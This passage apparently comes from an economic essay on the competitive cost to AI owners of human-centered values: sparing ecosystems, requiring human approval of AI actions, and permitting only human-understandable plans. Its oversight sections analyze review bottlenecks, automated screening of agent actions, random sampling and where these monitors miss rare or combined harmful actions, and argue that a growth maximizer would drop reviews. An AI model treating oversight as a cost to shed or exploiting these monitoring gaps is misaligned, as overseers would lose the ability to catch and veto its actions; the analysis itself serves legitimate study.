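Predictable rules should also remain useful. A power station takes years to pay for itself whether people or robots build it, so its builder needs some confidence that the rules won't change before then. Weak contract rules may matter less than they do now, because capable AI could investigate partners and negotiate safeguards, but it couldn't use negotiation to remove the danger from an owner strong enough to take the power station.

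None of this gives much protection to people who own little capital. The harm they would need protection from also depends on what an owner could want from them. Spain wanted labor in Peru, while settlers in North America wanted land. If machines are cheaper than forced workers, a ban on forced labor costs an owner nothing, because the owner wouldn't use forced labor anyway. A rule against taking people's land or energy could become more expensive, because machines would make both more productive. A fast-growing owner can afford to pay well for land and energy, so the rule costs it the most when people refuse to sell.

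## Sparing ecosystems

Nobody can pay an ecosystem to move, so an owner of AI that wants to spare forests, rivers and wild animals has to limit what it uses. The best measurements of what such limits cost come from studies of environmental regulation. For half a century, governments have imposed limits on some firms and not others, and economists have compared the two groups.

These comparisons count only the regulated firm's losses, which are what matter for a values tax. They leave out the benefit to everyone else, which can be much larger. Jeff McMahon's *Economist: Clean Air Regs Cost U.S. $21 Billion A Year* quotes the economist Chad Syverson, who compared the $21 billion cost with benefits of more than $100 billion.

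### Whether dirty production moves away

According to the *pollution haven hypothesis*, strict environmental rules drive dirty production to places with lax ones. If a country that protects its rivers loses its steelworks to one that doesn't, the pollution continues and the second country gains the income. Early studies mostly found no such movement. Some found that industries with high cleanup costs were leading exporters.

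*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) explains how strict pollution rules could drive firms abroad without the effect showing up in the data. Researchers usually measured how strict the rules were by an industry's spending on pollution control as a fraction of the value it added. Suppose foreign production becomes cheaper and the dirtiest firms in an industry close at home. Imports rise, but average spending on pollution control falls because the remaining firms are cleaner. Higher imports then appear alongside lower spending, even if strict rules also drove some firms abroad.

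To get around this, Levinson and Taylor used the location of dirty industries within the United States to predict each industry's pollution-control costs. They then looked at American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. A 1% rise in control costs went with a 0.4% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.6% rise from Canada. For the average industry, the change in net imports they attribute to regulation equaled about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists three other studies that found stricter American rules raised net imports.

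The effect of environmental regulation on trade varies by industry and trading partner. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that in most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs and is unrelated to their trade. The industries with the highest control costs also tend to be the hardest to move. Regulation did affect imports from developing countries, and trade in polluting industries that can move easily. Data centers may resemble these mobile industries, since they deliver their product over a cable and can be built wherever there is land, power and cooling.

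Levinson and Taylor's estimates link the level of costs to the level of net imports, which suggests that a rule that raises costs once moves some production abroad once. Production would keep moving only if the rules kept tightening, as American rules did in those years, or if a rival reinvested its gains at a higher return.

### Whether strict rules can pay for themselves

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often help firms compete. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three versions of this *Porter hypothesis*:

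- The weak version is that well-designed rules prompt innovation, whether or not the innovation is worth its price to the firm.
- The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as pollution taxes, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe particular equipment.
- The strong version is that the innovation often more than pays for compliance, so that regulated firms become more competitive.

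Only the strong version would eliminate the values tax. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, defend it by arguing that managers have limited attention and miss many profitable opportunities. They are answering the economists' joke that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up. Nearly 80% of the projects that companies carried out under a voluntary government lighting program paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies hadn't done them before joining.

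Most of their other evidence is company cases. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewelry maker, faced closure for breaking its water-discharge permits. It installed a system that purified and reused its plating water. The system cost $220,000, compared with about $500,000 for an ordinary treatment plant, and saved more than $115,000 a year. The cleaner water also improved the plating. Porter and van der Linde also suggest that strict rules can cost firms less than lax ones, because firms respond to a lax rule by adding a filter at the end of the pipe and to a strict one by redesigning the process.

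Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such cases are exceptions, because among the hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, a few were bound to gain. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, officials at four of the firms that Porter and van der Linde cite said that environmental protection was still a significant net cost. In 1992 Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control, and the estimated savings came to less than $2 billion.

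Later research supports the weak version better than the strong one. Ambec and colleagues cite a study that found a 1% rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in research and development spending. Several other studies found more environmental patents where rules were stricter. But a study of American paper mills found that strict rules tended to divert investment from productivity to pollution control. Both sides' examples can be true because the returns to research are very uneven. A few firms discover something that repays their full compliance costs, but the average firm doesn't recover them.

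The strong version looks even weaker for owners with equally good AI, because it depends on managers overlooking profitable options, and capable AI would overlook fewer. A growth maximizer's AI would find the water-recycling system without any rule, so a human-centered owner would gain no lead by installing it. The weak version may be more plausible. If AI makes research cheap, an owner that insists on clean production can direct more of that research at lowering its cost.

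In one explanation from Ambec and colleagues' review, every firm does too little research because rivals capture part of the benefit, not because of inattention. A rule that makes all firms adopt cleaner and more productive technology can leave them all better off. An owner that adopts the technology alone still pays for the research while its rivals share the benefit.

### What American air rules cost factories

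Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured the loss directly. Under American air law, the government checks every county each year for several pollutants. If a county exceeds the limit for one pollutant, factories there that emit a lot of it face stricter rules. A chemical plant can therefore be subject to strict rules one year and lax ones a few years later, while a cleaner factory next door is subject to neither. The economists used nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993 to track such plants over time and compare them with their neighbors.

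Under strict rules, polluting plants produced 2.6% less from the same labor, machines and materials. The true loss is probably larger, because the data measure output by revenue, so higher prices hid part of the fall, and because the worst-hit plants closed and left the sample. Correcting for both raises the estimated loss to 4.8%, which is about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of the sector's profits. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17%, while pulp and paper plants gained 2.5%. Carbon monoxide rules were associated with higher productivity, mainly at refineries, which is some support for Porter's hypothesis.

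Concrete plants in counties with strict pollution rules raised their prices by 2.7%, which made up for most of an estimated 3.3% fall in output from the same inputs (the 3.3% figure is statistically uncertain). They could do so partly because concrete is expensive to transport and their local competitors faced the same rules. An owner acting alone on its values would find it harder to raise prices. But it could choose the cheapest way to pollute less, whereas American regulators in those years generally told plants which equipment to install.

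The productivity loss in these data is a level effect. Productivity ended up lower, but nothing in the results suggests that it kept falling further behind. Greenstone and colleagues found that one year under strict rules still affected a plant two years later. Among plants at least three years old, the estimated loss was 1.7% when they counted only the current year under the rules and 3.1% when they also counted the two years before.

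How much a 4.8% loss of productivity would reduce an owner's resources depends on the economy. In the Solow model with today's capital shares, the owner eventually has about 7 to 8% less. If capital could produce without labor, the loss would instead lower the owner's growth rate. With yearly investment at 20% of capital and wear at 10%, growth would fall from 10% to about 9%. Over the 44 doublings available in the solar system, a growth-maximizing rival's share would rise from 1% to 16%. If equipment lost 30% of its value a year, as AI chips may, and growth again started at 10%, the rival's share would reach 78%. These figures are for an owner whose whole business is heavy industry under strict rules, so most owners would lose less.

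Workers bore a separate loss. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Walker, 2013) followed workers at plants that came under new air rules after 1990. Together they lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly from time out of work or lower-paid jobs. According to a summary by IZA, a labor economics institute, the average worker's total loss equaled 20% of earnings before the rules, and earnings began to recover only after about five years.

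Walker calls these losses one-time transitional costs. They add to the firm's values tax only if its owner chooses to compensate the workers, and then only as a single payment. Machines that move from a dirty process to a clean one need no compensation, so this cost should shrink as AI replaces workers.

### Why past costs may be too low

Greenstone and colleagues measured the cost of making factories cleaner. Pollution rules seldom stopped production altogether. By 1978, counties under strict rules produced more than 65% of polluting industries' output. The yearly chance that a polluting plant would close rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 3.7%. Most plants added equipment or changed a process and kept operating.

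Self-interest also kept even the least considerate factory owners from doing too much environmental damage, because their workers had to breathe, their customers had to eat, and their own families probably lived downwind. The rules required only somewhat more care than firms would have taken anyway.

A growth maximizer that runs on machines would have much less reason to keep its surroundings habitable. It could cover farms and forests with solar panels and data centers, use whole rivers for cooling, and let the climate warm until the heat damaged its equipment. A human-centered owner that refused to do this would give up most of what it could otherwise extract from the land. Leaving wild land alone could therefore become a much larger competitive disadvantage, even if the rule requiring it stayed the same.

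### How much a spared Earth would withhold

An owner who spares Earth's ecosystems would give up at most the use of the Earth. In that extreme case, a human-centered owner would leave the planet as it is and grow only in space, while a growth maximizer would use both.

| Resource | Total in the solar system | Earth's part |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 part in about 2 billion |
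| Mass of all the planets | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 0.2% |
| Mass of the four rocky planets | 1.2 × 10²⁵ kg | 50% |

The last row could matter because machines consist largely of metal and silicon, and half of the most accessible supply is in the Earth. But an owner could leave the Earth alone and still catch nearly all of the sunlight, because collecting it takes far less material than that. A shell of solar collectors around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square meters. At 1 kg per square meter, the collectors would use up 13% of Mercury.

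In the long run, then, sparing the Earth has a negligible level effect, and an even smaller one if the owner can reach other stars. This holds only because the Earth has a fixed size. An owner that wanted to leave half of *every* planet wild would give up half of the planetary material wherever it went.

The difficulty comes earlier, while owners are still confined to Earth. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 8,500 times people's present energy use, which would have to double 13 times to match it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By common estimates of the climate's sensitivity, roughly 1.2 watts of extra heat per square meter would eventually warm the surface by 1 °C. Over the whole planet, that is about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 30 times present energy use, which is only 5 doublings. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power, since the sunlight would have warmed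 the ground anyway, but it takes up land.

Suppose two owners start out equal, but one stops after 5 doublings to keep warming below 1 °C while the other continues to 13. The second owner then has more than 250 times as much energy. If neither can build an industry in space before then, the restrained owner starts competing for the solar system with less than half a percent of their combined energy. If machines in space can build more machines after only 5 doublings on Earth, the restrained owner loses almost nothing. The timing of space industry therefore matters much more than the Earth's tiny share of the Sun's output.

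In the unfavorable case, one owner's restraint wouldn't save the forests, because a rival's heat would warm the whole planet. Other owners, including any growth maximizer whose equipment the heat would harm, would have a strong reason to stop the rival well before that happened.

### Gas turbines in Southaven

Owners already compete over how quickly they can build, and environmental permits take time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, powered its first data center in Memphis with as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights group, said lacked permits. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

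For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulators described them as "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer. The company began installing them on August 1, according to the NAACP's complaint, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) summarizes. At least 27 were on site when the NAACP sued in April 2026, and by October the lawsuit concerned 69.

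The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that such lawsuits could threaten national security because the military relies on AI. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own request and held that the turbines don't count as mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. She hasn't yet decided on penalties or the NAACP's request for an injunction. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) notes that the two decisions set up an appeal.

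Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state lets such turbines run for up to 12 months, and gave some of them five more because the permanent turbines were late. The earliest turbines would therefore have gained xAI roughly 17 months of power before the permanent ones took over. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that xAI said in August 2026 it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. That could extend the gain to two years.

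Permits explain only part of this. The permanent turbines already had permits, so late equipment caused the five-month extension. An owner that had sought permits for the trailer-mounted turbines might also have waited less than 17 months.

The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, or about $64 million over 17 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. If the entire $20 billion investment that xAI has announced in Southaven had sat idle for those 17 months, the company would have forgone about $2.8 billion at a return of 10% a year, or 44 times the penalty. The real loss would surely have been lower, but even a tenth of that amount would exceed the penalty. A company that maximizes growth would therefore worry less about the fine than about a court order to switch the turbines off. A regulator had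 told xAI that it needed no permit, so the case is better evidence of the cost of waiting than of the company's values.

A single delay leaves an owner behind by a constant ratio but doesn't slow its later growth. If two owners double their computing power every year and one starts 17 months late, it always has about 37% as much as the other. Delays add up when an owner has to fund each data center with earnings from the last. Suppose it takes 24 months to build a data center and earn enough for the next, and waiting for permits adds 6 more. In ten years, the owner that waits completes four of these rounds while its rival completes five, so it grows 20% more slowly. It could recover much of that difference by applying for the next permit before it had the money to build.

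## Human approval as a bottleneck

An owner that wants people to approve what its AI does may have to wait for them many times a day, whereas a permit delays a data center only once. When people did the work themselves, approving it took up little of the total time. AI speeds up the work, but people don't read or deliberate any faster, so approval takes up a growing share of the total. As with other oversight, approval counts toward the values tax only if a growth maximizer would skip it.

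### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program they can share. The same reasoning applies to any work with a step that stays slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including one hour for people to review the result, and AI can do the other 99 hours of work *s* times faster.

1. The AI's part now takes 99/*s* hours, and the review still takes one.
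2. The project takes 1 + 99/*s* hours in total, so it is 100/(1 + 99/*s*) times faster than before.
3. As *s* grows, 99/*s* shrinks toward zero. The total approaches one hour and the speed-up approaches 100, but never exceeds it.

If human review takes a fraction *r* of a project's original time and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*), which approaches 1/*r* as *s* grows. A growth maximizer that also leaves the review to AI speeds up the whole project by a factor of *s*.

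| AI's speed-up | Speed-up with human review | Share of time spent on review | Rival's speed relative to the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 101 times |

The same rule makes the owner 8% slower than its rival in the first row and 99% slower in the last. Where each project funds the next, this delay lowers the owner's growth rate, and the reduction gets larger as AI improves.

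Other slow steps reduce the rival's lead because a growth maximizer has to wait for them too. If 10 of the 100 hours go to a physical test that nobody can hurry, the rival needs at least 10 hours and the owner with human review needs at least 11, so the rival can never be more than 10% faster. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies Amdahl's law to organizations and gives examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use and holding elections whose timing is set by a constitution. A growth maximizer would also have to wait to learn the drug's effects, but it might not have to follow the constitution's election schedule.

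An owner can also give its AI other work while it waits for approval. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the affected research used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, though their work was presumably less valuable, or OpenAI would already have been doing it. For an owner with many projects under way, the limit is then the hours people have for reviewing.

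### When output outgrows reviewing hours

Ten reviewers who each have 20 hours a week and need half an hour per decision can review 400 decisions a week. If the AI makes more than that, the owner has to let some through unreviewed, have reviewers spend less time on each, or accept a growing backlog.

| AI decisions per week | Share reviewed, at 30 minutes each | Minutes for each, if people review all | Wait after ten weeks, at 30 minutes each |
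|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 30 | none |
| 800 | 50% | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 1,600 | 25% | 7.5 | 30 weeks |
| 4,000 | 10% | 3 | 90 weeks |

Delays start before reviewers reach full capacity, because decisions arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times are random, a reviewer can handle μ decisions a day and receives λ, and each decision takes 1/(μ − λ) days on average, including the wait. If the reviewer can handle 10 a day, a decision takes a fifth of a day when 5 arrive daily, a whole day when 9 arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. An owner that wants quick approvals therefore has to pay for reviewers who are often idle.

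Hiring more reviewers keeps the queue short, but it makes approval a larger share of the total cost. If a review costs $50 in wages and the work costs $500, approval accounts for 9% of the total. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $5, that share rises to 91%.

Academic journals have this problem even though they didn't choose to use AI. In the opinion paper *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI to end up reviewing papers that AI has written, and he proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since its quality is no longer evidence about the research.

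### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within twelve months, the number of code changes each engineer merged into the company's software. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

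Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' cautious main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

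| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by insisting on careful review. The number of changes with a written comment grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), only a little more than the number of reviewers. With the same reviewing effort, the company could have kept commenting on 39% of its changes only by holding total volume to about 1.7 times the early-2025 level instead of 3.1 times, a reduction of 46%. It could also have hired more reviewers. The share of changes with any human review fell less than the share with written comments because reviewers approved many more changes without comment, and it is unclear whether they understood those changes.

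Careful reviews also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all changes came back down, but mainly because more changes bypassed human review.

The case counts partly against the bottleneck argument, since the company did reach its target. It also found no obvious harm from dropping the reviews. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat, and developers didn't return to fix AI-written changes more often than their higher overall activity would predict. If the dropped reviews would have prevented few expensive mistakes, a growth maximizer would be right to drop them, and an owner that kept them on principle would bear the full competitive loss. But reversals and quick fixes are crude measures. They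 miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain, and if those turned out to be expensive, even a growth maximizer would bring back some of the reviews.

### From writing code to releasing it

Approval is only one of the human steps between writing a program and getting people to use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but issued only 30% more releases.

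The economists summarize this with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that the next stage needs. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI output would be useless without proportionally more human effort. To see how tight a limit 0.25 is, take a single stage in which the two start with equal weight. Final output is then

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is AI output and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *X* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to 2^(1/3), or 26% above where it started. Amdahl's law would allow a doubling if people's part took half of the original time.

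Much of this human effort is work other than approval, such as deciding what to build and when to launch it. A growth maximizer also needs people for that work until AI can do it. Customer demand limits every owner too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The study is therefore better evidence that human steps slow AI down than that owners who require approval fall behind those who don't. It also covers software, where AI is most advanced, and measures quality only indirectly.

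### What the laboratories report about themselves

In a six-month period ending in summer 2026, over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. By mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. An intervention can be help, a correction or a decision about whether to proceed, so the intervention figure mainly suggests that agents still needed people to succeed. A growth maximizer would provide that help too. As agents need less help, a larger share of the remaining interventions will be those an owner requires on principle.

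Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show looser supervision. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most tasks from high-level prompts while people supervise and direct it. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

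About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. People can't have done most of this screening, because at ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 17,000 people. But about seven people could examine all of the roughly 700 decisions blocked each day, at five minutes each. These figures count against the idea that supervision must slow AI down, although they don't show how much the automatic screen missed.

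Both laboratories measured their own work, and self-reported figures can mislead even when a company is careful. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its typical engineer merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but it adds that this multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Outside evaluators may soon be able to check more directly, because Anthropic plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

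### How an owner can approve less

How much human approval an owner can give up depends on why it wants approval. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, checking some decisions may be enough. But an owner that thinks people should make the decisions themselves loses part of what it wanted each time AI decides without approval.

Random sampling works well for faults that recur. If 1% of an AI's actions are faulty, a person who inspects 300 of them at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one faulty action. That chance is almost the same whether the AI took ten thousand actions or ten million, so the reviewers' workload can stay the same as output grows. But if only one action in a million is disastrous, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Sampling therefore lets people correct recurring faults, usually after some harm has occurred, but doesn't let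 them veto actions they don't inspect.

People can keep that veto where it matters most by reviewing only high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the company's research on its coding agent, reports that most agent actions are low-risk, though some involve healthcare or finance. If people reviewed one action in 1,000 and took as long over each as before, the maximum speed-up in the 100-hour project would rise from 100 times to 100,000 times. But a machine would have to sort the actions first, because people couldn't do it at this speed. If the machine judged each action separately, it might also miss their combined effect, such as when a long series of small purchases gives a firm control of a town's water.

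The number of high-stakes actions will probably grow along with everything else the AI does. If output doubles every year, reviewing only one action in 1,000 postpones the bottleneck by about ten years. The AI can take reversible actions immediately while people keep the right to undo them. This removes the wait, but the right to undo an action loses its value once thousands of later decisions depend on that action.

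People can also approve policies instead of individual actions. A board might set the AI's aims, its budget and a list of forbidden means, and let it decide everything else. The time spent on review then no longer depends on the number of actions, but people give up their say in individual cases, including cases that nobody foresaw when the board wrote the policy. The wait between policies can also become a problem. If AI works 100 times faster than people did, a board that meets every three months leaves it to do what used to be 25 years of work between meetings. People can fill part of this gap by watching the AI and interrupting it when necessary. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use*, experienced users give agents more autonomy and actively monitor them.

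Policies are a better substitute for human approval when AI is obedient, because the AI tries to follow them as the owner intended.

Review by other AI systems removes the limit in Amdahl's law, because the review speeds up along with the work. People decide what the reviewing AI looks for and which cases it passes on to them. The main uncertainty is how good the review is. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had let those bugs through, so the review would have helped, but it would have missed the rest.

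Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of bad decisions together miss 0.1%, but three with identical blind spots still miss 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested this on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with 45 expert scientists judging the reviews. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers criticized most of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. Most of the criticisms only AI made were correct, so a mixed panel should catch more than either kind alone.

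These methods work best together. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a week, and another AI refers one in 10,000 to people, who spend half an hour on each. They also spend ten minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen actions. This takes 100 hours a week, compared with 500,000 if people spent half an hour on every action. If output grows tenfold, the total rises to 550 hours, nearly all of it for the referred cases. An owner that mainly wants to catch mistakes could therefore remain at only a small disadvantage for a long time, as long as the AI that refers cases is reliable. An owner that insists on a human decision for every action has no comparable way to reduce the hours required.

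### When decisions take seconds

In combat, a side that waits for human approval can lose everything at once. A missile that skims the sea at 300 meters per second may appear over a ship's horizon about 27 kilometers away, which leaves the crew about 90 seconds. If five arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve a response to each, the approvals take 100 seconds, which is longer than the crew has.

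American policy allows autonomous weapons to fire without a person approving every target. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also exempts some defensive systems from an extra review by senior officials if an operator supervises them and they protect crewed ships or bases against very fast or very numerous attacks. People decide when to switch such a system on and can stop it, but they don't approve each shot.

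Keeping a person in charge of each shot doesn't guarantee good judgment when there is little time. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's data showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress may have distorted how they read the data.

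*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND Corporation study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A single game is weak evidence about real wars. But a growth maximizer would also lose from an accidental war, so it has its own reasons to keep some military decisions slow.

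Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which could leave a president only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before it hits. Missile submarines ease that pressure because an attacker can't reliably find them, so the president can wait to learn whether the warning was real and still retaliate. The United States is spending more than $100 billion on its next generation of these submarines, and one benefit is more time for a person to think. An owner of AI could gain time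 in a similar way, with backups and defenses that would survive a rival's first move.

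## Allowing only plans that people can understand

More time for review doesn't help if people could never understand the plan. Suppose an AI that runs a country's power grid finds that the cheapest method is to make millions of small adjustments an hour, for reasons no engineer can reconstruct. An owner that allows only plans people understand has to run the grid in a simpler way. This owner has fewer plans to choose from than a growth maximizer, however quickly its people review them.

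### Choosing from fewer plans

Unless people can understand the best plan overall, the best plan they can understand will be worse. How much worse depends on how many plans people can understand and on how much better the very best plans are than the merely good ones.

Suppose an AI compares a billion plans, and people could understand one in a thousand of them. Suppose also that the understandable plans are on average as good as the others and vary just as much in quality. The human-centered owner then picks the best of a million plans, while the growth maximizer picks the best of a billion.

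If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights, ruling out plans that people can't understand makes only a moderate difference. The best of a billion plans is typically about 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. An owner who chooses from a million plans instead of a billion therefore loses about a fifth of the best plan's lead over the average.

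The loss is much larger if a few plans are vastly better than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes. If the worst plan has a quality of 1 and the exponent is 2, the fraction of plans with a quality above *q* is 1/*q*².

1. Among *N* plans, about *N*/*q*² are better than *q*.
2. This number falls to one when *q* is √*N*, so the best plan has a quality of roughly √*N*.
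3. For a billion plans that is about 31,600, and for a million it is 1,000.
4. The best plan overall is therefore about 32 times as good as the best understandable one.

| Share of plans people understand | Plans left, out of a billion | Lead over the average lost (normal) | Best plan overall relative to best understandable plan (Pareto, exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 6% | 3.2 times |
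| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 20% | 32 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 47% | 1,000 times |

The factor depends heavily on the exponent. When people understand one plan in a thousand, the factor falls from 32 to 10 if the exponent is 3, and rises from 32 to 100 if it is 1.5.

The more realistic distribution probably depends on the task. Physics limits how efficient a turbine can be, so many designs come close to the limit, and an owner loses almost nothing by choosing a design its engineers understand. Choosing which drug to develop or which company to found is more like the Pareto case, since a few choices earn far more than all the others.

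A human-centered owner falls further behind as AI improves unless people's understanding improves too. Suppose the AI can compare a trillion plans instead of a billion. If people still understand one in a thousand, the loss in the normal case shrinks from 20% to 14%, and the Pareto factor stays at 32. But if people understand only the same million plans as before, the loss in the normal case rises to 32%, and the Pareto factor rises to 1,000.

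The loss compounds if the plan determines how fast the owner grows (a growth effect), but not if the owner uses the plan once, for example to choose a site for its first factory (a level effect). Suppose the average plan yields growth of 4% a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of a billion plans then yields about 10.1% and the best understandable plan about 8.9%, which is 12% less. Over the 44 doublings available in the solar system, this difference would raise a growth-maximizing rival's share from 1% to about 28%.

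### Whether better plans are harder to understand

These calculations assume that understandable plans are as good as the rest on average, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They might be better, because a simple plan has fewer parts that can fail, and employees and partners can carry it out more reliably if they know what it is for. If understandable plans were one standard deviation better on average, the best of the million would reach about 5.9, and most of the loss in the normal case would disappear.

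Plans that people can understand might also be worse, especially in a contest. Rivals can foresee a plan they understand, and they have probably already tried the good plans that everybody understands. If understandable plans were one standard deviation worse on average, the owner would lose more than a third of the best plan's lead.

The AI may also misjudge its plans. When it picks the highest-rated of a billion plans, it tends to pick one that it has overrated. If its errors vary as much as the plans' true quality does, the plan it rates highest is really only about 4.3 standard deviations above average. If people could judge the plans they understand without error, they would find one at 4.9, so the restriction would be an advantage. People also make mistakes, so this example overstates their advantage. But to the extent that understanding a plan helps to catch the AI's errors, a growth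 maximizer would want that understanding too, so requiring it wouldn't count toward the values tax.

An owner is also better off if many plans are almost as good as the best one. Suppose a thousand plans come within 1% of the best, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that people understand. The chance that people understand at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 such plans, it is over 99%.

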